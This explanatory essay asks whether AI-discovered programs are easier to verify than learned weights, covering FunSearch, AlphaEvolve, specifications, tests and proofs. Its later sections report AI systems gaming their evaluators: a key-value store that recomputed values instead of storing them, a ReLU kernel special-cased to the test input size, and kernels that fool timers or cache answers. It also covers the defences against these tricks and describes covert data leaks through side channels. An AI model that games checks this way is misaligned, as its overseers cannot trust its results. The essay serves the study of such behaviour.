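# Can machine-discovered algorithms be verified more easily than learned weights?

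## Two ways an AI system can be improved, and what it means to verify each

An AI system such as a chatbot consists of ordinary software and learned weights. The software trains a neural network, runs it on specialised chips and connects it to tools. Training sets the weights, which are the numbers inside the network, often billions of them, that determine what it computes. AI systems now help to improve both parts. They write programs, such as faster code for a chip or a new rule for training, and they generate and grade material for further training, which changes the weights. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) also separates changes to an agent's memory, tools and surrounding code from "model self-evolution", which works through training.

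Somebody has to decide whether to accept each change. A common view is that this is easier for a program than for a set of weights, because people can read a program and sometimes prove things about it, whereas weights are a long list of numbers. Whether that view is right depends on how each kind of change is made and on what "verify" means.

### How a search for programs works

The best-documented program searches are FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues introduced FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) and tried it on the cap set problem, which is to find as many points as possible in an n-dimensional grid, with three positions along each axis, so that no three lie on a line. The user supplies a skeleton program with one piece left open and a function, `evaluate`, that scores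 each candidate. For cap sets, the skeleton adds points one at a time in order of priority and skips any that would complete a line. The search rewrites only the function that assigns the priorities.

Each round then goes as follows:

1. The system picks two earlier programs from a database, favouring high scores and short code. It pastes them into a prompt in ascending order of score, as `priority_v0` and `priority_v1`, and adds the empty header of `priority_v2`.
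2. A language model fills in the empty function. The model's own weights stay frozen throughout.
3. An evaluator runs the new program on a chosen set of inputs. It discards the program if the run exceeds a time or memory limit or produces an invalid output.
4. The surviving program enters the database with its score, and later rounds draw on it.

The database keeps several separate populations of programs, called islands. Every four hours, the system clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island, which keeps the whole search from getting stuck on one unproductive approach. A typical result took about a million samples from the language model. In eight dimensions, four of 140 runs found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any previously known. A computer can verify this result without relying on the language model. For each of the 130,816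 pairs of points in the set, exactly one other point would complete a line, and the computer checks that this point is not in the set.

AlphaEvolve runs the same loop on a larger scale. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any language, whereas FunSearch evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines. The user marks the blocks of code that the search may change, and the model returns its edits as search-and-replace instructions. The system then runs candidates through increasingly difficult tests, so that it can discard weak ones with little computation. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which is about computing with encrypted data on Google's AI chips, each round ends by returning to the database only programs that compile, are correct and rank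 near the top. By May 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the company was regularly using the system to design the next generation of those chips.

The term "discovered algorithm" can overstate what these searches produce. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four similar systems and classified every edit. The most common edit was retuning numerical constants, although structural edits were more likely to raise the score. About 30 percent of the lines the searches added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.

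The score also covers only what the evaluator runs. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems and saw it exploit loopholes, such as when the evaluator approximated a condition like "positive everywhere" by checking separate points. Pelleriti's team rescored the winning programs for programming-contest problems on the contest's private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 percent of the problems. In one case the public score rose while the private result fell by 1,610 rating points.

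### What a weight update is

A neural network computes an output f(x; w) from an input x and its weights w. To train it, a program measures how bad the outputs are on a batch of examples, as a single number L(w) called the loss. It then works out in which direction each weight would have to move to lower that number, and moves all of them a small step that way:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here ∇L(w) is the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight, and η sets the size of the step. Practical optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into updates, add refinements to this formula. Reinforcement learning uses a reward instead of the examples' correct answers, but it also makes small changes to the weights. A training run repeats the step many thousands of times. Subtracting the old weights from the new gives an exact record of the change, but that record is a list of billions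 of small differences, none of which a reviewer could question on its own.

An evaluator can also guide the training of a model's weights. Romera-Paredes and colleagues mention earlier systems that had a language model write puzzles and solutions, used an evaluator to discard the wrong ones, and trained the model on the rest. The evaluator checked the training examples, but that guarantees nothing about the retrained model's answers to new puzzles. In a program search, the evaluator at least runs the same program that will be deployed.

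That difference is real but modest, since anybody can also run the retrained model and score it. Testing works about as well for weights as for programs, so any large advantage programs have must come from something stronger than testing.

### Specification, test and proof

A function that returns the absolute value of a 32-bit integer can illustrate three terms. A *specification* is a precise statement of what a program must do. For this function, it is "for every input x, the output is x or −x, and it is never negative." FunSearch's developers call their scoring function a specification, but a score on selected inputs is weaker than a specification in this sense. A *test* runs the program on particular inputs, such as checking that it returns 3 when given −3. A *proof* is an argument that covers every allowed input. One step of a proof here is that if x is at least zero, the function returns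 x unchanged, so the output is not negative.

The other half of that proof fails because 32-bit integers run from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the smallest one has no positive counterpart. On ordinary processors, negating it gives the same negative number back. This is one bad input among 4.3 billion, so a million random tests would miss it more than 99.9 percent of the time.

An *SMT solver* finds this input easily. Such a solver is a program that decides whether a logical formula over integers, bit strings and similar data can be true. Given the formula "x is a 32-bit integer and the function's output is negative", it returns x = −2,147,483,648. If it had reported that no such x exists, that would have proved that the function's output is never negative for a 32-bit integer.

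A *proof assistant*, such as Lean or Rocq, is software in which a small core program checks every step of a proof. It can confirm, for example, that a + b = b + a for all natural numbers, which testing cannot do because there are infinitely many cases. People or AI systems can write the proof. Georgiev and colleagues report one case in which AlphaEvolve found a general geometric construction, a second AI system proved that it worked, and a third translated the proof into Lean.

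Finding a formal proof can be intractable, but checking one is fairly easy, as Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist who builds verified compilers and cryptographic code, explains in *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*. A formal proof is a sequence of applications of fixed rules, and the checker only has to go through them in order. So a proof from an untrusted source is as good as any other, provided that it proves the theorem you wanted.

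A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a program that violates the specification, and *complete* if it never rejects a program that meets it. Neither property is enough on its own, since a checker that rejects every program is sound and one that accepts every program is complete. More typically, a compiler rejects a program unless it can show that every variable has a value before the program reads it. Such a compiler is sound for that property but incomplete, because it rejects some programs that would have run without fault. Most interesting properties of behaviour are undecidable for most programming languages, as Chlipala notes, so no checker for them can be sound, complete and certain to finish on every program. Builders of verification tools usually keep soundness and accept that their tools will reject some good programs.

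### Preserving the output or changing it

A *meaning-preserving change* should leave every output the same and alter only the time or memory the program uses, so the old program serves as the specification. Chlipala's *safe recursive self improvement with verified compilers*, for example, describes a compiler whose output program must return the same results as the source program on any inputs. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, customers should likewise start with code that is already correct but needs better performance.

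Novikov and colleagues used the old program in this way when optimizing FlashAttention, a widely used GPU kernel (a small program that runs in parallel on a graphics processor and does one step of a network's arithmetic). During the search, they compared every modified version with the original on random inputs. The final version ran 32 percent faster than the original, and human experts confirmed that it was correct for all possible inputs.

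A *meaning-changing improvement* should give different and better results. For example, a new optimizer such as Lion, which was discovered by program search, is supposed to produce different weights from the old optimizer, so we can't verify it by checking that the two outputs match. Researchers usually judge whether it is better by running experiments.

| | Outputs should stay the same | Results should be different and better |
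|---|---|---|
| **Program** | Faster GPU kernel; chip circuit with unnecessary bits removed | New optimizer, loss function or scheduling heuristic |
| **Learned weights** | Reordering the neurons within a layer; rounding weights to fewer bits (outputs should stay close) | Fine-tuning; reinforcement learning; editing a fact the model has learned |

Much of the program work that people cite as verifiable sits at the top left of this table, while nearly every weight update that matters sits at the bottom right. Comparing a proved kernel with a fine-tuning run therefore changes both the row and the column, so part of the apparent advantage of code may come from being in the left-hand column. For example, reordering neurons changes the weights but is trivial to verify, because if the incoming and outgoing weights of a layer move together, the network computes the same function, apart from rounding.

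Some changes combine both kinds. AlphaEvolve found a new heuristic for cutting large matrix multiplications into blocks, which made a kernel used in training Google's Gemini models 23 percent faster on average and shortened training by 1 percent. The heuristic only picks the block sizes. Its choices differ from the old heuristic's, but the multiplication stays the same whichever sizes it picks.

### The claim in two versions, and a doubt

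One version of the claim is about people. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) credits human-readable code with "interpretability, debuggability, predictability and ease of deployment." The example is a rule for Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Novikov and colleagues write that Google chose AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning, which would have produced a neural network, partly for these qualities and partly because the code performed better. The rule takes seven lines. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

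−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score, other objectives aside. A reader can work out what this does. The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more when they differ, so the rule prefers machines on which the job would take a small and balanced share of both resources. With c = m = 0.5 the score is −3; with c = 0.2 and m = 0.8 it is −5.25. A reader can also see where the formula breaks: a job that requested no processor time would make it divide by zero. And since Borg applies the rule only to machines that it has already found able to run the job, a bad score can waste capacity but cannot send a job to a machine too small for it. The rule recovers on average 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources.

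Some discovered programs are harder to read. Georgiev and colleagues mostly used AlphaEvolve to evolve programs that search for a mathematical object, and they say those programs are hard to interpret, although the objects they find can be studied. In 2026 Google DeepMind quoted its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, describing a circuit design as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the company's next chips. An engineer who finds a circuit counterintuitive needs some basis other than reading the design for accepting it.

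Chlipala argues that tools can analyse source code, and that formal verification can cover in advance every situation a program might meet. Code also comes in separate modules, which can be specified and proved one at a time, whereas a skill in a human brain is probably spread across many places. Chlipala is doubtful about systems that rely mostly on deep learning, and thinks it unsettled whether they could even satisfy a good definition of alignment. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, goes further and proposes that powerful networks should write formally verified code, which people would then deploy instead of the networks.

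Either version can hold without the other. A person can misread seven lines of Python, and a solver can establish that two stretches of machine code are equivalent even if nobody could follow either. The version about analysis would give far more assurance to someone deciding whether to accept a change.

Like a program, a trained network is an exactly known computation. It is a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and simple functions such as max(0, z), and every number in it can be inspected. For example, a one-line proof shows that a single neuron computing max(0, 2x − 1) never gives a negative output. A standard network of fixed size also lacks the open-ended loops that make verifying programs undecidable in general. Romera-Paredes and colleagues call verifying design specifications for neural networks "notoriously hard", but it is possible in some cases. Daggitt (2025), in *Developing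 programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents*, points to a decade of progress on algorithms that formally verify simple, linear specifications of small and medium-sized networks.

A toy example by the blogger gelisam (2026) has the same shape as the absolute-value function. A small trained network is right on almost every input, so a handful of tests would suggest that it is always right. The blogger analyzes the weights directly, in time proportional to their number, to try to show that none of the network's mistakes falls in a region marked as unsafe. The analysis does not locate the mistakes, which would take exponential time.

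## Stating what the new program must do

Somebody had to mark a region as unsafe before the analysis of gelisam's toy network could begin. Checking a program also requires a specification, which a person usually has to supply before the search starts. The specification can be an existing program, a logical description of the right output, or a list of things that must never happen.

### A reference program, a postcondition or a list of prohibitions

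The easiest way to state what a new program must do is usually to point to an existing one. For a meaning-preserving change, the old version already provides an answer for every input, including odd ones that no document mentions, and nobody has to write the requirements in formal logic. A simpler program can also serve as the reference. Engineers at Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, had an AI agent build a server compatible with the Redis database. They ran a plain table of keys and values next to it and compared the two after every operation. This caught basic errors but couldn't test the code that depended on timing. A reference program also passes on its own bugs, because a faster kernel that reproduces a wrong result counts as correct. And it can't specify a meaning-changing improvement, such as a new optimizer.

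A *postcondition* is a logical statement that must be true of the output when the program finishes. It leaves the method open, so a very different program can meet it. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, describes lean-zip, a compression library written in Lean. Its developers proved that compressing any data x at any setting s and then decompressing it returns the original:

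decompress(compress(x, s)) = x

AI agents then repeatedly rewrote the library for speed, and Lean rechecked the proof after each change. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a library written in Rust, although other libraries were faster. A one-line specification was enough to check a long series of rewrites. But a program that returned its input unchanged would also satisfy that specification, so someone still has to measure the size of the compressed files.

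It is easy to write an incomplete postcondition. *The Specification Spectrum*, which discusses how to test AI-written code, suggests checking a sorting function by confirming that each item in the result is no larger than the next. An empty list meets that condition, so a function that always returned one would pass. The postcondition must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

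A weaker kind of specification lists only what the program must not do. It must not crash, divide by zero, read memory outside its own data or let parallel threads corrupt each other's work. Nearly the same list suits every program, and tools can check much of it without a description of the program's purpose. Other prohibitions are specific to a business. For a payment system, Lorica suggests that money must not disappear during a transfer. But a program that does nothing violates none of these rules. A ban on dividing by zero would catch the flaw in the Borg scheduling formula, but it would not show whether the formula places jobs well.

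These options are available for most programs, but nobody knows how to write any of them in full for most of what people want from a chatbot's weights.

### How a program can meet its specification and be wrong

Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a non-empty list of integers. Here are four candidate postconditions for the result r, with the results that each would accept for the list [5, 3, 7]:

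| Postcondition | Accepted results |
|---|---|
| r is not negative | 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on |
| r is at least as large as every item | 7, 8, 9 and so on |
| r is one of the items | 3, 5, 7 |
| r is one of the items and at least as large as every item | 7 |

The specification in the top row comes from *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026). A program that always returns 0 meets it on every list, so even a sound verifier can accept this useless program with a valid proof.

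To see how often AI-written proofs are this empty, Vempaty and colleagues used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny programmer writes each postcondition in an `ensures` clause, and the verifier tries to prove that the code meets it. The team reproduced a method that Li and colleagues published in 2025, in which a language model writes a program in Dafny, the verifier checks it and a compiler translates it into Python. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to generate ten programs for each of the 164 short exercises in the HumanEval benchmark. The verifier accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs, or 99.1 percent.

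They then ran a purely syntactic check on the accepted programs to see whether the code had an `ensures` clause that names a predicate or function from the accompanying specification. Only 1.9 percent had one. On two other benchmarks the shares were 2.7 and 2.3 percent.

Vempaty and colleagues warn against reading too much into the 1.9 percent. A missing reference does not prove that a certificate is empty. The clause `ensures r == 2*x` is a good postcondition but fails their check because it names no predicate, while a clause that names a predicate defined as "true" passes. A more reliable figure is the 94.7 percent of accepted programs that had no `ensures` clause at all. For those programs, the verifier had established properties such as termination, which belong on a list of prohibitions, but no general statement about the answer.

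The likely cause is the example in Li's prompt, which has no postcondition and puts the expected answers in statements that Dafny checks only when the program runs. The team blames the metric, not the method, which is fair, since 92.6 percent of the programs passed HumanEval's ordinary tests. But only 1,270 of the 1,640 passed a stricter set of tests, so the verifier had accepted at least 355 programs that failed them.

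Requiring proofs to refer to the specification does not solve the problem. Vempaty and colleagues also built their own system, which rejects any component whose proof doesn't do this, and had it produce programs in Rust. On one benchmark, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs failed hidden tests (11.5 percent), and on another, 229 of 1,545 did (14.8 percent). Weak specifications could explain these failures, but so could errors in the translation to Rust or in the tests themselves, and the study does not separate these causes.

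A further check tested the specifications directly by turning each postcondition into a small program and running it on right and wrong answers, to see whether it accepted the right ones and rejected the wrong ones. Of 1,316 programs that were verified and also passed the hidden tests, 535 (41 percent) passed this and other checks, including one on the inputs that the specification allowed. So a correct program with a proof often came with a specification that would also have let an incorrect program through. This may not matter much for a single program, but it matters a great deal if the specification will be used to check later rewrites, as lean-zip's is.

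### The database that stopped storing data

A search that rewards speed will favor programs that exploit weak specifications, even if nobody intends it. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel et al., 2026) describes Jitskit, in which AI agents write a complete key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a key and returns it on request. The user describes the hardware, the expected workload and the required properties on three "cards". The agents then design, write and measure one version after another.

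One run had made no progress for about 12 rounds when throughput rose about sixfold. A human reviewer, surprised by the gain, read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that reads values. The benchmark computed each test value from its key and a small seed. The new program stored only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value on each read. Every byte it returned was right, so it passed the correctness tests. In an example specification from the paper, with 250 million keys, 100-byte values and a memory limit of 8 GB, the values would fill 25 GB and the seeds 4 GB.

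When the team ran Claude Code on data from a photo service, without Jitskit's extra agents, it also produced a store that recomputed values instead of keeping them.

In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), from the same Berkeley group, identified two separate faults in this case. The first is a *requirement gap*, a difference between what people intend and the requirements they record. Nobody had written that the store must keep whatever a client supplies. The second is a *model gap*, a difference between the conditions the check assumes and those the program meets in use. The check assumed predictable values. They argue that a proof based on the same requirements and assumptions would close neither gap.

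That is true as stated, but a better specification could have ruled out the recomputing program. Suppose it had required that, for every key and every possible value, a read returns the value last written. The program violates this as soon as a client stores a value of its own, so no sound verifier could accept it. The example card in Liu's paper already has a read return the last value written, but it leaves out "every possible value". Covering every value takes a proof, because a benchmark can test only some of them.

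Whether other shortcuts count as cheating depends on the specification. On a set of requests recorded at Meta, Jitskit produced an index that used each key directly as a position in an array, with no hash function to spread the keys out. This was fast because the recorded keys were densely packed integers, but with text keys the store would silently return wrong results. When the system reran the tests with scrambled keys, the agents had to add a real hash function, which reduced throughput by 17 percent. Liu and colleagues add that if the deployment is meant to have dense integer keys, the user should write that on the card, and the same shortcut becomes a legitimate specialization.

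Zheng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) had similar trouble with the same tool. In *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks*, they gave Jitskit a 50-dollar budget to build a key-value store, and it produced a fast one that lost updates. The agent had exploited gaps in the plain-English description of how several operations should interact. The researchers propose a library of formal specifications for common operations and guarantees, which people review once and then reuse. These specifications can still have gaps, but people can find and amend them because the statements are precise.

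### Specification as the bottleneck

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, specification becomes the bottleneck. They write for Runtime Verification, a formal verification company, so they have a commercial interest in this claim, but their argument doesn't depend on it. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions, but not that the formal model matches the real code or that the theorem expresses what people want.

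Both mismatches occur when AI writes the formal part. Tolmach and Klaus recount a case in which researchers asked Claude for a formal specification of the code that Etcd, a data store, uses to keep several machines in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the specification from the appendix of the paper that introduced Raft, the underlying protocol. The result passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading models, such specifications scored near 100 percent on syntax and about 46 percent on agreement with the actual code.

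In another case, researchers gave an AI translator a deliberately false step of algebra: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, because 3^(x+2) is 9 times 3^x. The translator declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and a statement of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is impossible, so the false step became a provable theorem. A program's specification can likewise become trivially provable if it assumes something about the input that no real input satisfies. Another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite tested an agent on graduate-level mathematics. Lean accepted 89.5 percent of the agent's statements as well formed, but only 60.5 percent were faithful to the original.

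A person specifying a program must make choices that no proof search can settle. For a queue that several threads share, they must decide whether items have to leave in the order they arrived, whether a request for memory can fail, and which operations must appear to other threads as a single step. Experts worked for years on the specification for seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines with a machine-checked proof of correctness.

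Experience with Jitskit supports the same conclusion. A complete run cost a median of 63 dollars, and Liu and colleagues report that most of the effort went into closing the gap between what people meant and what the agent could measure. CRA's *Beyond Code* (2026), a report from the computing research community, recommends as its first step research into tools that question users to bring out their unstated assumptions. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) identifies four gaps between what people want and what software does in production, and concludes that verifying a program against its specification closes only the gap between those two.

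Stating what the new program must do is much easier, though, when it only has to preserve the old program's behavior. If the old program has run satisfactorily for years, it already embodies most of the choices about the queue, and the reviewer can require the same outputs. Success with faster kernels is therefore weak evidence about programs that have no predecessor.

### What the right outputs leave out

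Krentsel and colleagues give an example of a complete specification of outputs. A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers must return (x + y) mod 256 for each of the 65,536 pairs of inputs. This specification does not cover the circuit's speed, power consumption or behaviour when hot, each of which would need its own requirement.

Omissions about memory are the simplest to fix. When Liu's team set a memory limit of 8 GB, the first workable store used 8.0 GB while idle, because the agent had given all of it to the index, and ran out of memory within 30 seconds of the test. The researchers added a field for spare memory to the card, and the same agent then left about 15 percent free. They hadn't thought to ask for this because any experienced engineer would have done it. The length of the test led to another omission. None of the stores reclaimed old space, since nothing filled up in 30 seconds,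 and several would later have hit a fixed limit and shut down.

A program is normally replaced to make it run faster, but a proof about the new program's outputs does not cover its running time. The blog post *The engine knew the row numbers* (2026) discusses an AI-built database engine whose formally verified code gives correct answers on every database. Part of its speed depends on how a standard benchmark numbers its rows, so a user with other data would get correct answers but might not get the advertised speed.

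A program's running time can also leak information. Suppose a program compares a typed password with the stored one, and an optimizer changes it to stop at the first wrong character. The new version is faster, but an attacker who can measure the delay learns how many leading characters were right and can guess the password one character at a time. Both versions return the same answer for every input, so a proof that their answers match would not reveal the problem.

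Chlipala uses an email server to show how such leaks get past a specification. An employee asks for a list of messages, and the specification lets the server return them in any order, perhaps so that it can read them from disk in the quickest order. A hostile server can choose the order based on what is in the boss's inbox. Each reply still meets the specification because it contains exactly the right messages. Ten messages can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so a single reply can leak 21 bits of the boss's mail.

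This freedom is an example of *nondeterminism*, where the specification allows several outputs for the same input. Fixing the order would remove it, but the server could still leak information through a *side channel*, an indirect effect such as the time it takes to answer. If its designers fix the total time too, the server may still write to memory on a schedule that depends on the boss's mail, and a spy's program on the same cloud machine may be able to detect that.

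Security researchers use a requirement called *noninterference*. If two states of the world differ only in what an observer should not know, the observer must see the same thing in both. This covers delays as well as messages, as long as the specification counts delays among the things the observer can see. It does not protect against signals that the specification omits.

Many different output programs behave the same as a given source program, and a compiler can find new optimizations only if it is free to choose among them. But a compiler that serves many customers could use that choice to encode one customer's confidential code in another customer's program. Any search for faster programs has the same problem, because it needs more than one acceptable answer.

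Chlipala's remedy is to write down a menu of acceptable deterministic behaviours and let the system pick one. The difference lies in when the choice happens. Under the loose specification, the server may choose afresh in every situation:

for every state s, there is an allowed order that the server returns.

With a menu F of fixed rules, it chooses once:

there is one rule f in F such that, for every state s, the server returns f(the employee's own messages in s).

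F might contain "newest first", "oldest first" and "by sender". Whichever rule the server picks, the boss's inbox can no longer influence the order, because it is not an input to the rule. The designers can add a faster rule later if they first check that it is safe. Chlipala and colleagues have used a similar approach to prove that compilers do not introduce timing leaks. Each run of the compiler must choose one deterministic behaviour, which may depend only on non-secret parts of the program's state.

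Whoever writes the menu must make sure every entry is acceptable, since a hostile program may pick the worst one. A rule about the order of messages also doesn't control how long the reply takes. An ordinary search that rewards only speed is unlikely to produce a program that deliberately smuggles out data, and accidental timing leaks are the more likely problem. The full remedy is worth the effort when the reviewer doesn't trust whoever wrote the program, which may well be the case when an AI system writes code that will handle other people's data.

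## Testing a discovered program: what tests miss and when they amount to proof

Given a specification, the easiest check is to run the new program on a sample of inputs and compare its outputs with those of a reference program. For most programs this gives only limited evidence of correctness, and the evidence is weaker still if the search that found the program rewarded passing the tests. For a few kinds of program, though, a small number of tests is enough to prove the program correct.

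### What a run of passed tests is worth

The absolute-value function fails on only one of its 2³² inputs. The chance that n random tests include that input is

1 − (1 − 2⁻³²)ⁿ ≈ n / 2³²

A million random tests have about a 0.02 percent chance of finding the fault. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take almost 13 billion random tests, so going through all 4.3 billion inputs in order would take fewer tests. Testing every input is impossible for a function of two 64-bit numbers, which has 2¹²⁸ inputs.

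If a program passes a large number n of random tests, a tester can be 95 percent confident that it fails on fewer than about 3/n of all inputs. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, trained a language model to write GPU kernels and compared each kernel with its reference on 1,000 random inputs, noting that earlier work had used only five. For a kernel that passes every test, this increase lowers the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate from 45 percent to 0.3 percent.

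These figures apply to a single program chosen before testing. A search tries many programs and keeps the ones that pass. A kernel that is wrong on 30 percent of inputs has a 17 percent chance of passing five random tests. If a search produces 20 such kernels, the chance that at least one passes is over 97 percent. If that kernel is also fast, the search will use it as a starting point for new programs.

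Running more tests fixes that problem. A worse problem, which more tests of the same kind don't fix, is that all of these figures give the failure rate only for the kind of input the tester draws. If every test input lies between 0 and 1, a program can pass a million tests and still fail on every negative number.

### Kernels fitted to the test inputs

KernelBench is a widely used set of 250 problems. In each one, a language model is given a short program in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, and has to write a GPU kernel that computes the same thing faster. The standard tests mostly use inputs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the prompt includes the code that generates them.

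In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave these problems to seven leading models in May 2026. Each model had five attempts at each problem, and its fastest correct kernel counted. They then tested the kernels on four sets of inputs: the original numbers, and those numbers multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1.

One problem is to write a kernel for ReLU, the function max(0, x). GPT-5.5 wrote one that returned the input unchanged if its size was exactly 4,096 by 393,216, as in the test. That output is correct when no number is negative, and the kernel scored a 374-fold speedup because it did no computation. For any other size the code called a proper ReLU kernel, so tests that varied only the size would have missed the fault, but the negated inputs exposed it.

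Under the standard rules, GPT-5.5's kernels were on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch. Under the stricter rules they averaged only 0.88 times PyTorch's speed, and no other model did better. Zhang and colleagues had added the hidden tests, but they had also switched on a PyTorch setting that lets it use the GPU's fast matrix hardware, as practitioners normally do. Without that setting, a kernel that merely uses the same hardware looks like a big improvement, so the drop can't all be attributed to cheating.

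The effects of the two changes differ by type of problem. On chains of several operations, the fairer baseline alone lowered GPT-5.5's figure from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests then lowered it only to 0.85. The hidden tests mattered more on single operations than on chains. They lowered the figure from 1.37 to 1.17, and the baseline then lowered it to 0.90. Of the 250 problems, the baseline alone made a large difference to at least one model on 53, the hidden tests alone on 29, and both on 6.

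So most of the drop in speed came from timing the kernels against a slow baseline. On 26 of the 100 single-operation problems, at least one model had a kernel that passed the standard tests but failed the hidden ones, which is better evidence about correctness.

Some of these failures were ordinary mistakes. In a problem with several operations, GPT-5.5 computed a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. This formula is mathematically correct, but it can subtract two nearly equal numbers, which magnifies rounding errors. The error stayed below 0.0001 on the standard inputs but reached 0.236 on the tripled inputs.

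Some wrong kernels also passed the hidden tests. Zhang and colleagues had two language models read the code of the 453 kernels that passed every test and still beat PyTorch. Both models flagged the same six, and the team concluded that four of them were real hacks. One kernel applied a list of multipliers along the wrong dimension of a 32,768-by-32,768 matrix. The final result was an average over a billion random entries, so the mistake barely changed it.

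Another of the four verdicts seems too strict. That kernel computes a running product and stops once the product is exactly zero, leaving the remaining outputs at zero. Zero times any finite number is zero, so the kernel is wrong only if an infinity or an invalid number comes later in the list. But four is probably too low, because one of the two judges flagged eight more kernels on its own. The team describes these as incorrect algebra that happened to stay within the permitted error.

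When the researchers removed the test inputs from the prompt and asked again, the models produced sound kernels for all four problems. Four problems is a tiny sample, but hiding the inputs is easy and makes sense, since a model can't easily fit a kernel to numbers it hasn't seen. Hiding them may protect less well in a long search. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model that learns after each attempt which hidden test it failed could adjust its outputs until they pass, without fixing the underlying fault.

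They also dropped three problems that no test could have fixed. In one, the reference program subtracts the mean from groups of numbers and then averages the results, which always gives zero. GPT-5.5's kernels simply returned zeros in all three cases, with speedups of up to 235-fold. Those kernels correctly implemented a faulty specification.

### Kernels that fool the timer

A kernel can also return the right answer but appear faster than it is. A GPU can process several queues of tasks, called streams, at the same time, but KernelBench's timer measured only the main one. In early training runs, Li and colleagues found that 82 of their 250 kernels put work on an extra stream, so the timer stopped before that work had finished. The apparent overall speedup was 18-fold.

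Making the timer wait for every stream solved this, but changing the prompt did not. After the timer fix and other repairs, the average speedup was 3.12 and the median 1.42. Those figures were measured against KernelBench's default baseline, so the correction that Zhang's team made might lower them too.

Users on GitHub found another trick in the same project. The kernel returned an object that delayed its computation until the correctness check accessed it, after the timer had stopped. Li and colleagues now require the output to be an ordinary block of numbers with memory already allocated. They also use another model to inspect any kernel whose reward jumps suddenly, and give that model the three most similar past exploits for comparison.

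Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, counted such tricks on a larger scale. They work at NVIDIA and set AI agents to optimize 235 kernels taken from current AI models. Their checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5 percent. The four most common reasons were:

| Trick | Submissions | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Computing with fewer bits than the problem calls for | 259 | Tighter limits on numerical error |
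| Replacing the timer's own functions | 134 | Comparing the functions' memory addresses before and after the run |
| Hiding work on another stream | 100 | A ban on extra streams |
| Saving the answer during the correctness check and returning it during timing | 67 | Fresh copies of the inputs at new addresses for every run |

Some agents hid compiled machine code in text strings, where a reviewer of the source code could not read it. The benchmark therefore runs each submission in a separate process, has a language model inspect the code, and requires a person to review any kernel before it becomes a new baseline.

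The most dependable of these defences change the test so that a trick no longer works. But each was designed for a trick that somebody had already noticed. The 14.5 percent figure includes only what the checks caught, and nobody knows how much they missed.

A physical limit can catch some tricks that nobody has thought of. Lin and colleagues calculate the shortest time in which the hardware could do each task:

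shortest time = max(operations ÷ peak operations per second, bytes ÷ memory bandwidth)

In the ReLU problem, for example, the input has 1.6 billion four-byte numbers, so a kernel that reads them all and writes as many back moves 12.9 GB. The GPU that Zhang's team used moves at most 4.8 TB per second, so this takes at least 2.7 milliseconds. A kernel that finishes sooner has skipped some of the reading or writing. Lin and colleagues treat any such result as a reason for an audit, not as proof of cheating, because the formula is based only on the size of the data. A legitimate shortcut, such as returning zeros where the answer is always zero, could also finish in less time than the limit.

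Other tricks harm the benchmark more than they would harm a user. In *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026) saw a model call PyTorch's standard routine and then run a "custom kernel" that only added zeros to the result. The output was correct, but the custom kernel contributed nothing. To catch such tricks, they trace whether the program can reach any custom kernel and use a language model to look for kernels that do nothing useful.

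Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, saw small models copy the reference program. They gave no reward to any answer that used PyTorch's own operators, and they also switched to a more capable model because they thought hacking appears when a task is too hard. Difficulty may be part of the cause, but greater ability alone doesn't prevent hacking, since the ReLU kernel came from the strongest model in Zhang's comparison.

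### When a finite set of tests is a proof

Tests reveal little about an arbitrary program because it may treat any single input as a special case. If the program's structure rules that out, a few tests can show how it behaves on every input.

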